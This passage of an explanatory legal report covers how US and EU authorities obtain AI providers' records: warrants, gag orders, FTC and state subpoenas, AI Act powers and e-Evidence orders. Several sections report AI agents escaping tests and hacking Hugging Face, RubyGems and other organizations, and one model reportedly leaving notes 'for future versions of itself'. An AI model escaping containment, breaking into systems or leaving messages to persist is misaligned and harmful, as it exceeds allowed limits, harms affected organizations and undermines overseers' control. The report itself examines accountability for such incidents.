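A provider can also contact the police voluntarily, but the Act does not require it to, so OpenAI did not violate the Act when it banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account without telling the police. Federal law does require providers to report apparent cases of child sexual abuse material they know about to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes the reports on to police. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, more than 800 for every government request for content it received. Police who receive a report may then seek a warrant for the rest of the account.

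Users often learn about a warrant late. Police do not have to notify a user when they use a warrant to get content from a remote computing service. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to tell the user, except in emergencies or when the law forbids it. OpenAI sometimes also tells users about a preservation request.

Prosecutors can bar a provider from telling a user about a demand for records by getting a nondisclosure order, or gag order, under section 2705(b) of the Stored Communications Act. To issue one, a judge must have reason to believe that telling the user would endanger someone, cause a suspect to flee, lead to the destruction of evidence or the intimidation of witnesses, or otherwise seriously harm the investigation. The Act sets no maximum length for these orders. Since 2017, Justice Department policy has generally limited federal prosecutors to requesting orders of one year or less,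 but state prosecutors don't have to follow it.

A gag order also overrides the notice clause in a deployer's contract. Suppose a law firm's prompts to Claude contain its clients' secrets, and prosecutors serve a warrant on Anthropic with a one-year gag order. The firm does not know about the warrant, so it cannot assert privilege before Anthropic hands over the prompts. OpenAI notifies users once an order expires. A defendant can then ask a court to exclude the evidence, but someone who is never charged has no trial in which to ask.

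## How regulators get records

Regulators more often want to know what the provider did, including how it tested the model and what it told the public about the risks, while police usually want to know what a customer did with the model. In 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, several state attorneys general and the European Commission demanded records from AI providers. Many of these demands followed incidents in which the providers' own AI agents escaped from tests and hacked other organizations.

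### Why a provider's own records are easier to get

When OpenAI runs an agent in its own test, it writes the prompts, and the transcript is a business record much like an engineer's email. No customer is involved whose privacy the Stored Communications Act could protect. The Fourth Amendment also gives OpenAI little protection, because courts have let agencies demand business records without probable cause since the 1940s.

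Customers' chats are much harder for regulators to get. Since *Warshak*, large providers have insisted on a warrant before disclosing content. Civil agencies such as the FTC cannot apply for one because warrants are for criminal investigations. In the 2010s, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission asked Congress for another way to get content from providers, but Congress did not create one. Civil agencies can still subpoena basic account details.

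These limits apply even when the agency is investigating the provider. If the FTC suspects that a chatbot encourages teenagers to harm themselves, it can demand the provider's test results, internal studies and records of complaints, but the provider can still refuse to hand over the teenagers' chats. The provider would have weaker grounds for refusing if courts decide that the Stored Communications Act does not cover chatbots, but users would still have Fourth Amendment protection, which *Chatrie* strengthened.

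An agency can often get what it needs in other ways. Users can volunteer their own chats. Florida's June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI describes conversations between minors and ChatGPT, according to theinnovationattorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. Families can supply that kind of evidence from their own accounts or devices. An agency can also subpoena a deployer's logs. Some regulators can inspect the books of firms they supervise, such as broker-dealers, without a subpoena. An agency can also ask the provider for statistics, such as how many conversations a classifier flagged for self-harm each month.

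Records are hardest to classify when a customer's agent misbehaves. Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent breaks into a supplier's website. The transcript shows how the provider's model behaved, but it also contains the retailer's prompts. The provider could reasonably object to producing the transcript but would have much less reason to withhold its engineers' report on what went wrong, perhaps with the retailer's words redacted.

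### What US agencies can demand

The FTC's main tool is the civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena under section 20 of the FTC Act. It can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. A commissioner must sign it, and it must describe the conduct under investigation and the law that conduct may have broken.

A company that objects to an FTC demand must first discuss it with the agency's staff. It can then petition the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand, normally within 20 days of receiving it. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the company risks punishment for contempt only if it disobeys the court. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the court asks whether the agency has authority to investigate, whether the demand is clear enough and whether the information is reasonably relevant. Agencies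 usually pass this test, so a company is more likely to get a shorter date range than to defeat the whole demand.

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order a company to file a special report, even if it does not suspect the company of wrongdoing. In September 2025, the FTC sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, asking among other things how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. Special reports are a good way to learn what logs an industry keeps and for how long. They are less useful for reconstructing a single incident, because they consist largely of answers the company writes for the agency.

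State attorneys general issue subpoenas under their own consumer protection and investigation laws. If a company refuses to comply, the attorney general generally has to seek a state court order, and the company can ask a court to cancel or narrow the subpoena. A company based elsewhere can also argue that the state's courts have no jurisdiction over it, though this is hard for a provider with many paying customers in the state. Some recipients have argued that a demand punishes them for their speech. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld an order blocking a Texas demand to a media watchdog on that ground. An AI provider would need similar evidence of retaliation, and if its own agent had carried out a hack, the attorney general would have an obvious legitimate reason to investigate.

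The table compares these tools with the EU powers described later in this section.

| Power | What it can reach | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| FTC civil investigative demand | Documents, written answers, testimony | The FTC asks a federal court for an order |
| FTC special-report order | Written answers to the FTC's questions | A court order, and daily penalties after a formal notice |
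| State attorney general's subpoena | Documents and, in many states, answers and testimony | The state asks a court for an order |
| AI Act, Article 91 | Documentation and other information about a general-purpose model | A fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, Article 92 | The general-purpose model itself | The same fine |
| AI Act, Article 21 (not yet in force for high-risk systems) | Logs of a high-risk system that its provider controls | Action by national authorities, including fines |
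| GDPR, Article 58 | Personal data and other information, including chats | A fine of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher |

### The FTC and New York inquiries

Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* reported the FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic on 30 September 2026. The FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands on 14 October, as Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reported the next day. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), a summary of Curi's report, says each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing, and privacy policies. A 2023 FTC demand to OpenAI, partly about false statements that ChatGPT made about real people, was 20 pages long.

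These details come from one unnamed person familiar with the investigation, but the combination of subjects is plausible for a consumer protection case. Companies can break the law by misleading customers, so the FTC would want to compare a provider's safety advertising with its incident records. The reported subjects do not include customers' chats.

On 26 October, the FTC went further and demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Testimony can help an agency find records because staff can ask a witness under oath which logs exist, who can search them and what the company has deleted. The FTC also planned to send demands to outside AI organizations, according to Bot Mutiny. Any that test models for the providers may have kept their own copies of the results.

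The New York attorney general's subpoena to OpenAI, dated 12 June 2026, demands records on advertising, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, and how it handles consumer and health data, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The subpoena also covers the treatment of minors and older people, and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Hoodline (2026) reports that it also seeks product road maps and material from testing and from OpenAI's safety team.

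Reports differ on how many states are involved. eWeek reports 42, while the Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) mentions "several states". OpenAI promised to respond "constructively". Tom's Hardware describes the subpoena as a way to gather information, not a formal accusation.

OpenAI can answer most of these questions from its own files. Questions about sycophancy are harder to answer, because the best evidence of whether ChatGPT flatters vulnerable people is its replies to them. New York could start with OpenAI's test results and internal measurements, then ask people who have complained to share their chats.

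### The Hugging Face subpoenas

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models had escaped from a test. A coalition of 15 states then sent the company a letter demanding transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI had no legal duty to answer the letter, but Alabama followed up with a subpoena in August, and California did the same at the end of September.

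California subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider investigation of incidents involving the company's models, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports only that the state wanted more detail about the models' security and risks.

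Alabama published its demand in full. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) relies on the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. It is dated 20 August and gave OpenAI until 14 September to answer 16 requests. They include:

- all documents about the intrusion and the testing that led to it;
- every account, credential, network and computer system involved;
- how and when OpenAI found out;
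- the safety measures in place, and the names of employees who had raised concerns about testing;
- other incidents in which an OpenAI model or agent used credentials on public services or broke into a system;
- notes that a model reportedly left "for future versions of itself".

The subpoena defines "document" as any record, however OpenAI created or stored it. The requests should therefore cover the agent's full trace, including its hidden reasoning, even though none of them mentions transcripts or hidden reasoning by name.

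The request about other break-ins extends beyond OpenAI's own tests, so it would cover the transcript if a customer's agent hacked a website. OpenAI could then raise the objections that protect customers' chats. It has no similar objection for the Hugging Face run, but it could argue that an accident during internal testing did not deceive any consumers in Alabama. The state could reply that it needs the records to find out whether OpenAI's public statements about safety were true.

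Alabama also told OpenAI not to destroy relevant documents and to report any loss immediately. For each missing document, OpenAI must explain who destroyed it, when, how and why. Someone at OpenAI must swear that the documents produced are "authentic, genuine, and what they purport to be". An investigator looking into an agent that ran months earlier could usefully copy these instructions.

The technical instructions fit AI records less well. They ask for most documents as page images, with details such as an email's sender and a meeting's invitees. The list of details includes an MD5 hash, a type of checksum, but has no field for the model version, session or request number. A separate instruction helps by requiring databases in their original format, with whatever an investigator needs to read them. A future subpoena should expressly apply that instruction to agent logs.

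California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, accusing it of obstructing his investigations and operating without proper safeguards (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications", and that it withheld details of all the incidents it knew about.

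If the state's account is accurate, California had received no transcripts of the agents' runs, though companies often produce documents in stages after negotiating over scope. Messages to outsiders could show what OpenAI told other companies, but not whether its staff ignored a warning during the attack.

California gained another way to get these records when it sued OpenAI, because a plaintiff can use civil discovery. The case covers more than the subpoenas. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk.

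Regulators can also seek records from the organizations that the agents affected. According to Duball, OpenAI said on 30 September that it had sent incident notices to 100 outside entities. Those organizations have the notices and may have server logs of what the agents did. A regulator could use these to check whether OpenAI's records are complete.

### State laws that require incident reports

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description in plain language and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. The law does not require the developer to attach logs, and it does not give the office a right to demand them.

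A hack by an AI agent may not qualify as a critical safety incident under SB 53. The law covers a developer's loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer could plausibly argue that a break-in that exposed some files but injured nobody meets neither definition.

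SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years. This gives the attorney general a specific record to subpoena, but it covers the company's policies, not a particular agent's actions.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar to California's law. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made developers record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amended act appears to give regulators incident reports but no general right to logs.

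An investigator can still learn of an incident through either law, but the attorney general then needs an ordinary subpoena to find out what the agent did.

### What EU authorities can demand

The AI Act gives the European Commission direct powers over providers of general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude. The Commission's AI Office has been able to use them since 2 August 2026.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request the documentation that the Act requires and any further information it needs to check whether a provider is complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. Article 91 doesn't mention transcripts, but if an agent attacked another company, the Commission could justify requesting the agent's transcripts because they would help show whether the provider had properly assessed the model's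 risks.

Unlike the FTC, the European Commission can penalize a refusal without first getting a court order. It can fine a provider that ignores a request or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The provider can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access through an API or to the source code. A provider that refuses can face the same fine. The office would still need records to establish what a model did in July, because an evaluation can only show what the model is capable of, such as breaking out of a test. The office also has limited staff for this work, with 36 people in its evaluation unit in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday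 with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

Article 21 expressly lets national authorities demand access to the automatic logs of a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, if the system's provider controls them. This power and the duties to keep those logs will not apply to high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. A firm that sells such a tool may say that it does not control the model developer's log, so an authority should also ask what the firm can retrieve from the developer.

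Data protection authorities have the broadest access to customers' chats. Article 58 of the GDPR lets them order a company to provide any information they need for their work, including personal data. They can also inspect its premises, following EU and national procedures. In March 2023, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data and gave it 20 days to report on the steps it had taken.

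Data protection authorities do not normally need the warrant that US police would need to get a chat from OpenAI. Because their job is to enforce data protection law, they could read a sample of chats to check whether a provider handles children's data lawfully, but not simply to help a supplier prove that a retailer's agent placed an order. A company can challenge an order in court, and national law may limit access to material covered by professional secrecy.

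### Does the research exemption cover an escaped agent?

OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office some documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know more about the summer's breaches and whether they had affected organizations in the EU.

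The companies may have a defence in Article 2(8) of the Act, which excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares in an interview for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that the Act is "product legislation" built around placing products on the market. On that view, a company still testing a model has no product for the Commission to regulate. But Gori sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply at this stage.

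The Commission takes the opposite position. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. It also believes OpenAI should have reported a May incident in which its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. This suggests that the Commission does not think the exemption covers every accident during testing.

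The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that escapes by accident and attacks a real company fits that definition badly, so the Commission would do better to rely on the duty to assess risks throughout a model's life.

The exemption gives a provider a weaker reason to withhold records than a defence against a fine for the test itself. Once a provider puts a model on the market, the technical documentation must describe how the provider tested the model and what it found. The Commission can request that documentation and further information about the tests under Article 91. The exemption would also be hard to invoke for a model already on sale when it escaped. It matters most for a model that the provider never releases, and a company could have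 a legitimate reason to abandon a model after it hacked someone.

The courts may eventually have to decide. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. People familiar with the plans said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

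## Getting records held in another country

An AI user, the provider and the server can each be in a different country. Suppose an investigating judge in Lyon wants a French suspect's ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's Irish company supplies the service to people in France, but the chats may be on servers in the United States. The judge cannot send French police to search servers there, so she needs either a law that lets her order the company to hand over the chats or another government's help.

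### US orders for data stored abroad

American investigators rarely need foreign help to get records from an American provider, wherever the records are. This was in doubt until Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act in March 2018. In December 2013, a federal magistrate judge in New York had issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft stored the emails in Dublin and refused to produce them, although its American staff could retrieve them. A federal appeals court ruled for Microsoft in 2016 because it found no sign that Congress had meant such warrants to apply abroad. The government appealed, but after the Act passed, the Supreme Court closed the case without deciding who was right.

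Section 2713 of the Stored Communications Act, added by the CLOUD Act, requires a provider to preserve or disclose records in its "possession, custody, or control" even if they are stored outside the United States. Investigators need the same subpoena, court order or warrant as they would for a record stored in California. If OpenAI's engineers in San Francisco can retrieve a chat from a server in Frankfurt, OpenAI will struggle to argue that a US warrant does not cover it.

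Control is harder to judge when a foreign subsidiary runs the server. Propp (2023), in *Navigating Toward an EU-U.S. Agreement on Electronic Evidence*, notes that the meaning of the phrase varies with the facts. A US parent has a better argument that it lacks control if only the subsidiary's staff can open the data, but a court may ask whether the parent could tell them to open it.

A provider would gain little here by arguing that the Stored Communications Act does not cover chatbots. Section 2713 would then not apply, but US courts were ordering companies to produce documents from abroad long before Congress enacted that section in 2018. In the *Marc Rich* case of 1983, the federal appeals court in New York required a Swiss commodities trading company to comply with a grand jury subpoena for records in Switzerland, because the test was whether the company controlled the records, wherever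 they were held.

### Agreements that let foreign police ask directly

The Stored Communications Act bars US providers from disclosing content to foreign governments, even when the crime, the suspect and the victim are all in the requesting country. The second part of the CLOUD Act allows executive agreements that lift this bar, so the other country's authorities can send orders directly to a US provider.

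The United States has concluded two of these agreements. The one with the United Kingdom took effect in 2022 and the one with Australia in 2024 (Deedman and Propp, *The U.K.-U.S. Data Access Agreement*, 2025). Talks with Canada and the EU have been slow.

British and Australian authorities may not use the agreements to target a US person or anyone located in the United States. They also may not target a foreigner to get information about a US person. The CLOUD Act's definition of a US person includes companies incorporated in the United States, so if British police suspected a Delaware company of using an AI agent to defraud people in London, they could not use the agreement to get that company's prompts from OpenAI. Orders must also concern serious crime, which the UK agreement defines as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years.

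British authorities made 20,104 requests in the first two years, but fewer than 1 percent used the law designed to produce evidence for trial. Most of the others relied on interception warrants, which in Britain also cover stored messages. British courts generally do not admit material from those warrants, so whether a suspect's chats can be used in a British trial may depend on which kind of order the police used.

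The agreements remove legal obstacles, but a provider's obligation to comply has to come from the requesting country's law. Deedman and Propp report that some British companies have been reluctant to answer American requests, because without a clear duty under British law they might seem to be handing over customers' data voluntarily.

### Mutual legal assistance

Countries without such an agreement normally have to use mutual legal assistance, in which one government obtains the evidence for another. A request to the United States for the content of somebody's chats goes through roughly these steps:

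1. An investigator or prosecutor drafts a request that describes the offence, the account and the records.
2. The country's central authority, usually its justice ministry, checks and translates the request and sends it to the US Justice Department.
3. The Justice Department checks it against the treaty and US law, and often asks for more facts.
4. A government lawyer applies to a federal judge for a warrant and serves it on the provider.
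5. The provider gives the records to the US authorities, who review them and pass them to the foreign central authority.

Requests often stall at the third step, because a US warrant requires probable cause and many other countries use a different standard. A French judge may have good grounds for her order under French law but still lack the specific facts an American judge needs to find probable cause.

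The best published figures on how long requests take are old. President Obama's surveillance review panel reported in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. The Council of Europe's cybercrime committee found in 2014 that six to 24 months was normal. The European Commission was still citing the ten-month average in 2018, and in 2025 Deedman and Propp wrote only that responses often take "many months". An investigator should plan for a wait of most of a year.

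OpenAI's policy on government requests provides for one renewal of a preservation request, so its US company could stop preserving the data after 180 days, about four months before the average cross-border request was complete. The requesting authority should therefore send its preservation request at once and press for the warrant before the 180 days run out.

The same policy lets OpenAI's US company answer some foreign demands directly, where US law permits. The Stored Communications Act generally lets a provider give a foreign government non-content data, so the judge in Lyon might get account data such as a name and login times without waiting for a treaty request.

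EU countries have had a quicker system among themselves, the European Investigation Order. The authority that receives one has 30 days to accept it and 90 more to carry it out. But Ireland, where many American technology companies base their European businesses, stayed out of the system when the EU created it in 2014.

### The EU's production orders

Since 18 August 2026, a judge in one EU country has been able to order a provider in another to hand over data without first asking that country's government. The rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *European Production Orders and European Preservation Orders for electronic evidence* (2023), usually called the e-Evidence Regulation. They apply in every EU country except Denmark, and only in criminal cases.

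The judge sends a certificate of the order to the provider's addressee without having to find out where the server is. The addressee is an office or legal representative that the provider has named in the EU to receive orders. A company with no European office still needs an addressee if it has a significant number of users in an EU country or aims its business at one.

| Order | Who can issue or approve it | Which offences |
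|---|---|---|
| Production of subscriber data, or of network addresses needed only to identify a user | A judge or public prosecutor | Any |
| Production of traffic data or content | A judge | Those with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and certain others |
| Preservation of any of these data | A judge or public prosecutor | Any |

The three-year threshold refers to the maximum sentence the law allows, so it covers many ordinary frauds and thefts. Other qualifying offences include terrorism, as well as payment fraud, child sexual abuse and hacking when committed by computer. Police can also start an order if a judge or prosecutor with the authority to do so approves it. An authority can also issue an order on behalf of a suspect or accused person, according to *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026). For example, a defendant whose chats support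 an alibi could ask for one.

The Regulation's categories are clearer for AI records than the American ones. Content means any digital data other than subscriber or traffic data, so it includes prompts, outputs, files and memories. A safety flag could count as content or as traffic data, but an investigator needs a judge's approval either way. The definition of content does not exclude hidden reasoning that the provider has stored.

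The provider has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety. When an order seeks traffic data or content, the issuing authority must usually notify the country where the addressee is. That country then has ten days to refuse, for example because the data are privileged or the order would plainly breach a fundamental right. The provider normally waits until the ten days end. In an emergency, the provider sends the data without waiting, and the notified country has 96 hours to object to their use.

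The judge in Lyon could skip the notification if she had good reason to believe that the suspect lived in France and had committed the crime there. Nobody in Ireland would then review her order unless the company resisted it.

A European preservation order lasts 60 days, and the issuing authority can extend it by 30. If the authority confirms within that time that it has issued a request for production, the provider must keep the data for as long as needed to fulfil the request. That request can be a mutual legal assistance request, so the order can protect records throughout a slow treaty process, which may outlast OpenAI's 180-day preservation period.

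As with American preservation letters, both kinds of order reach only data that exist when the certificate arrives.

A provider that ignores an order risks a fine of up to 2 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Before any fine, the issuing authority must ask the addressee's country to enforce the order, and that country must confirm that the order is enforceable.

The order should normally go to the service provider that is the controller of the data under the GDPR. For a consumer chatbot, that is the AI company, but when a French retailer runs a purchasing agent through an API, the retailer is usually the controller and the AI company only its processor. A German court investigating the agent's purchases would therefore normally approach the retailer first, probably with a European Investigation Order, since a shop may not be a service provider under the Regulation. The court can go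 directly to the AI company if it cannot identify the controller or if approaching the controller might harm the investigation, as it easily could if the retailer's own managers were suspects.

The processor must tell its customer about the disclosure unless the court asks it not to. The Regulation gives extra protection to systems that a provider runs for a law firm or other privileged professional. It also gives extra protection to data that a provider hosts for a public authority, which only that authority's own country can order the provider to produce.

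A prosecutor can also issue an order to identify an unknown user, whatever the offence, and the order can cover network addresses, ports and times. The Regulation does not settle whether an investigator could supply a prompt and ask who typed it, as US agents did with the Sherlock Holmes question. A provider could object that this would require searching every user's content under an order meant for less sensitive data.

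### Whether AI providers are covered

The Regulation does not mention AI models. It covers domain name services and electronic communications services such as email. It also covers other online services that let users communicate with each other, and those that store or otherwise process data for users if storage is "a defining component" of the service.

A chatbot does not fit the first of these categories well. The Regulation's introductory text excludes services whose users can communicate only with the provider, unless the service qualifies in another way. Someone chatting with Claude is communicating only with Anthropic's system. Shared features change this. For example, the group chats that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2025 let users talk to each other.

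The storage test is more promising. The same text describes processing as producing or altering data "by means of computer processing power", which a model does when it responds to a prompt. The dispute will be about storage, and the outcome may differ between two products that run the same model.

| Service | Is storage a defining component? | Likely covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Chat app with saved chats, files and memory | Yes, since people return to old chats and build on them | Probably |
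| Hosted agents, or an API that saves conversations | Yes, since the agent needs the saved state to continue its work | Probably |
| API that only answers requests, with logs kept for abuse monitoring | Doubtful, since the logs serve the provider | Unclear |
| API with zero data retention | No | Probably not |
| Cloud platform that resells models | Yes for the customer's stored data; the Regulation names cloud hosting as an example | Yes |

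The way OpenAI sells memory and file storage makes it hard to argue that people use ChatGPT to get answers and that the history is only a convenience. Judge-Raza (2026), in *EU e-Evidence*, expects the Regulation to cover many companies that sell software as an online service. A provider would also find it awkward to tell a French court that it does not store or process data for users if it tells American courts that it is a remote computing service and that the Stored Communications Act therefore protects its users' chats.

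Nobody tells a company in advance that the Regulation covers it. A provider that believes it isn't covered can object when the addressee's country tries to enforce an order, so the first real tests will probably come when a provider refuses to comply. Until then, an investigator who wants records from a plain API would be wise to prepare a treaty request as well.

### Gaps in national implementation

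The Regulation applies directly, but under a companion directive each country had to pass a law by 18 February 2026 requiring providers to name an addressee. In March, the European Commission began infringement proceedings against 22 countries. By August, 11 had adopted laws, six had published drafts and ten had made nothing public, according to Conventus Law's *EU e-Evidence day one is approaching* (2026). The 11 include Denmark, which has its own parallel rules.

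According to Morgan, Guard and Rexin, in *e-Evidence Orders are coming, what can your organisation do to prepare?*, authorities can currently send orders only to an addressee in a country that has passed its e-Evidence law. They may therefore be unable to send an order to a provider whose representative is in a country without one.

Ireland was the most worrying gap, and it closed just in time with a law dated 15 July 2026. The law makes a new Director of Criminal Justice International Cooperation responsible for enforcing orders. HaystackID's *The eight hour clock starts today* (2026) quotes the Irish justice minister's estimate that more than 600 providers could name an addressee in Ireland and receive hundreds of thousands of production orders a year. If that is even roughly right, the small new office will have little time to study each order.

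Authorities and providers are supposed to exchange orders and data through a secure EU network. ComplexDiscovery's *The EU's E-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* (2026) reported that the network was still under development in the spring. The network limits each transmission to 25 megabytes, which is ample for a text conversation but may be too little for an agent session with hundreds of screenshots. When files are too large or the network is unavailable, the Regulation allows other secure channels, including a provider's own portal for police requests.

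By late September, Morrison Foerster's client guide *How to Prepare for an EU Law Enforcement Request* (2026) reported that authorities had nevertheless begun making requests under the Regulation.

### When EU and US law conflict

Suppose a judge in Lyon orders OpenAI's addressee in Ireland to produce chats stored on servers that the American company controls. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation requires OpenAI to produce them within ten days. The Stored Communications Act, if it covers ChatGPT, forbids the American company to disclose their content to a foreign government. Judge-Raza warns that a valid EU order does not make the disclosure lawful in the United States.

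Article 17 of the Regulation covers this kind of conflict. OpenAI has ten days to file an objection that explains the American law and why it applies. It cannot object merely because the data are in the United States. If the judge wants to maintain her order, a court in France must review it, and OpenAI does not have to produce the data in the meantime.

The French court must first decide whether US law prohibits this disclosure. OpenAI's objection could be weak on this point, because the federal judge in the Tumbler Ridge case found in December 2026 that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If the French court finds no prohibition, it must uphold the order.

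If it does find one, it weighs the two countries' interests, a process lawyers call comity review. It considers what the American law protects, where the suspect and victim live, where the crime took place, how serious it was, how closely the provider is tied to the United States, and what penalties the provider would face there. For a French suspect accused of robbing a French victim in Lyon, most of these factors favour France.

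A win in a French court would not solve OpenAI's problem, because that court cannot suspend an American law. The company would have to break one country's rules or persuade the judge to accept a treaty request instead. Participants at a May 2026 discussion for the Atlantic Council's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) doubted that Article 17, which no court had yet applied, would help much, because it gives courts a list of factors rather than a fixed rule. The participants were anonymous, and Microsoft, which has an interest in the question, supported the paper.

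American investigators face a similar obstacle in the GDPR. Under Article 48, a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is not recognized or enforceable in the EU unless it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The article leaves room for other legal grounds for a transfer, but European data protection authorities read those grounds narrowly and can fine a company for an unlawful transfer.

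Article 48 matters most when the data are still in Europe. If a provider has already lawfully moved a French user's chats to the United States, a US warrant can reach them there without a new transfer from the EU.

A US judge can also weigh the foreign law. The CLOUD Act has a special procedure for this, but a provider can use it only if the customer is not a US person and does not live in the United States, and only if disclosure might break the law of a country that has an executive agreement with the United States. France has no such agreement, so OpenAI would have to rely on the general comity principles that courts developed before the Act, which give the judge wide discretion.

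An agreement between the EU and the United States could remove most of the conflict. Talks began in 2019, paused while the EU finished its own Regulation and resumed in 2023. Participants in the Atlantic Council's discussion described them as well advanced before the US administration changed in 2025, but "currently frozen". The Atlantic Council blames the wider political quarrel, including the US president's demands for Greenland. ComplexDiscovery points to an older disagreement over form, in which the United States wants a framework followed by separate deals with each country, while the EU wants one agreement for all its members. Both explanations may be right. The two sides resolved the same disagreement over form in their mutual legal assistance treaty by using a framework and 27 side agreements, which Propp says delayed the treaty by five years.

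Investigators can work around part of the problem. The American ban does not apply to preservation, because preserving records discloses nothing. The judge in Lyon could order OpenAI to preserve the chats, obtain the suspect's account and login data through a production order, and send a treaty request for the content in case OpenAI objects. She should also seize the suspect's phone, which may make the other steps unnecessary.

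### What data residency and encryption change

Many providers let business customers choose to store their data in Europe (data residency). This can help a company comply with the GDPR and give a provider better grounds under Article 48 to contest a US order. The order can still reach the data, because section 2713 applies to data the provider controls, wherever it is stored. In June 2025, a senior lawyer for Microsoft in France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that the company would never pass French data to US authorities without French consent. He added that this had never happened.

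Data residency may also cover only part of the record, because safety scores and identifiers can go to one company's systems while the prompts go to another's, as happens with Claude on Azure.

Sovereign hosting goes further by putting the service under European ownership or control. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act has four levels of assurance, from storage in Europe to full European ownership and control. The higher levels make a real legal difference. If a French company with no American parent or business runs an open-weight model (one anyone can download) on its own servers in Paris, a US court will usually have no power over it, and US investigators will have to ask France for help. A French company that also sells in New York is much easier for a US court to reach. A company that only forwards prompts to an American provider's API gains little protection, because the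 American provider may keep a copy.

Such hosting is expensive, and European suppliers cannot yet match the capacity of the large American clouds. It also changes which governments can get the records but doesn't put the records beyond the reach of all governments, since a French court can order a French host to produce its logs as easily as a US court can order OpenAI to produce its own.

Encryption can also protect records if only the customer holds the key. Neither the Stored Communications Act nor the e-Evidence Regulation requires a provider to decrypt data it cannot read, so an order would produce only encrypted data. Customer-managed keys stored in the provider's cloud give weaker protection because the provider's systems may be able to use them. The United Kingdom can require a company to remove encryption the company applied, and it reportedly served such a notice on Apple, but that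 power does not clearly extend to a customer's own key.

Encryption also cannot hide a prompt from the provider's machines while the model is answering it, and a log or safety system may save a copy before the text is encrypted with the customer's key. A deployer that relies on its own key should ask whether that key also encrypts abuse logs and flagged content.

When only the deployer holds the encryption keys, investigators can get readable records only from the deployer. If the deployer is a German hospital, American prosecutors will probably need Germany's help to get them. If the hospital has lost the key, nobody can read the log.

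### Civil lawsuits and Chinese law

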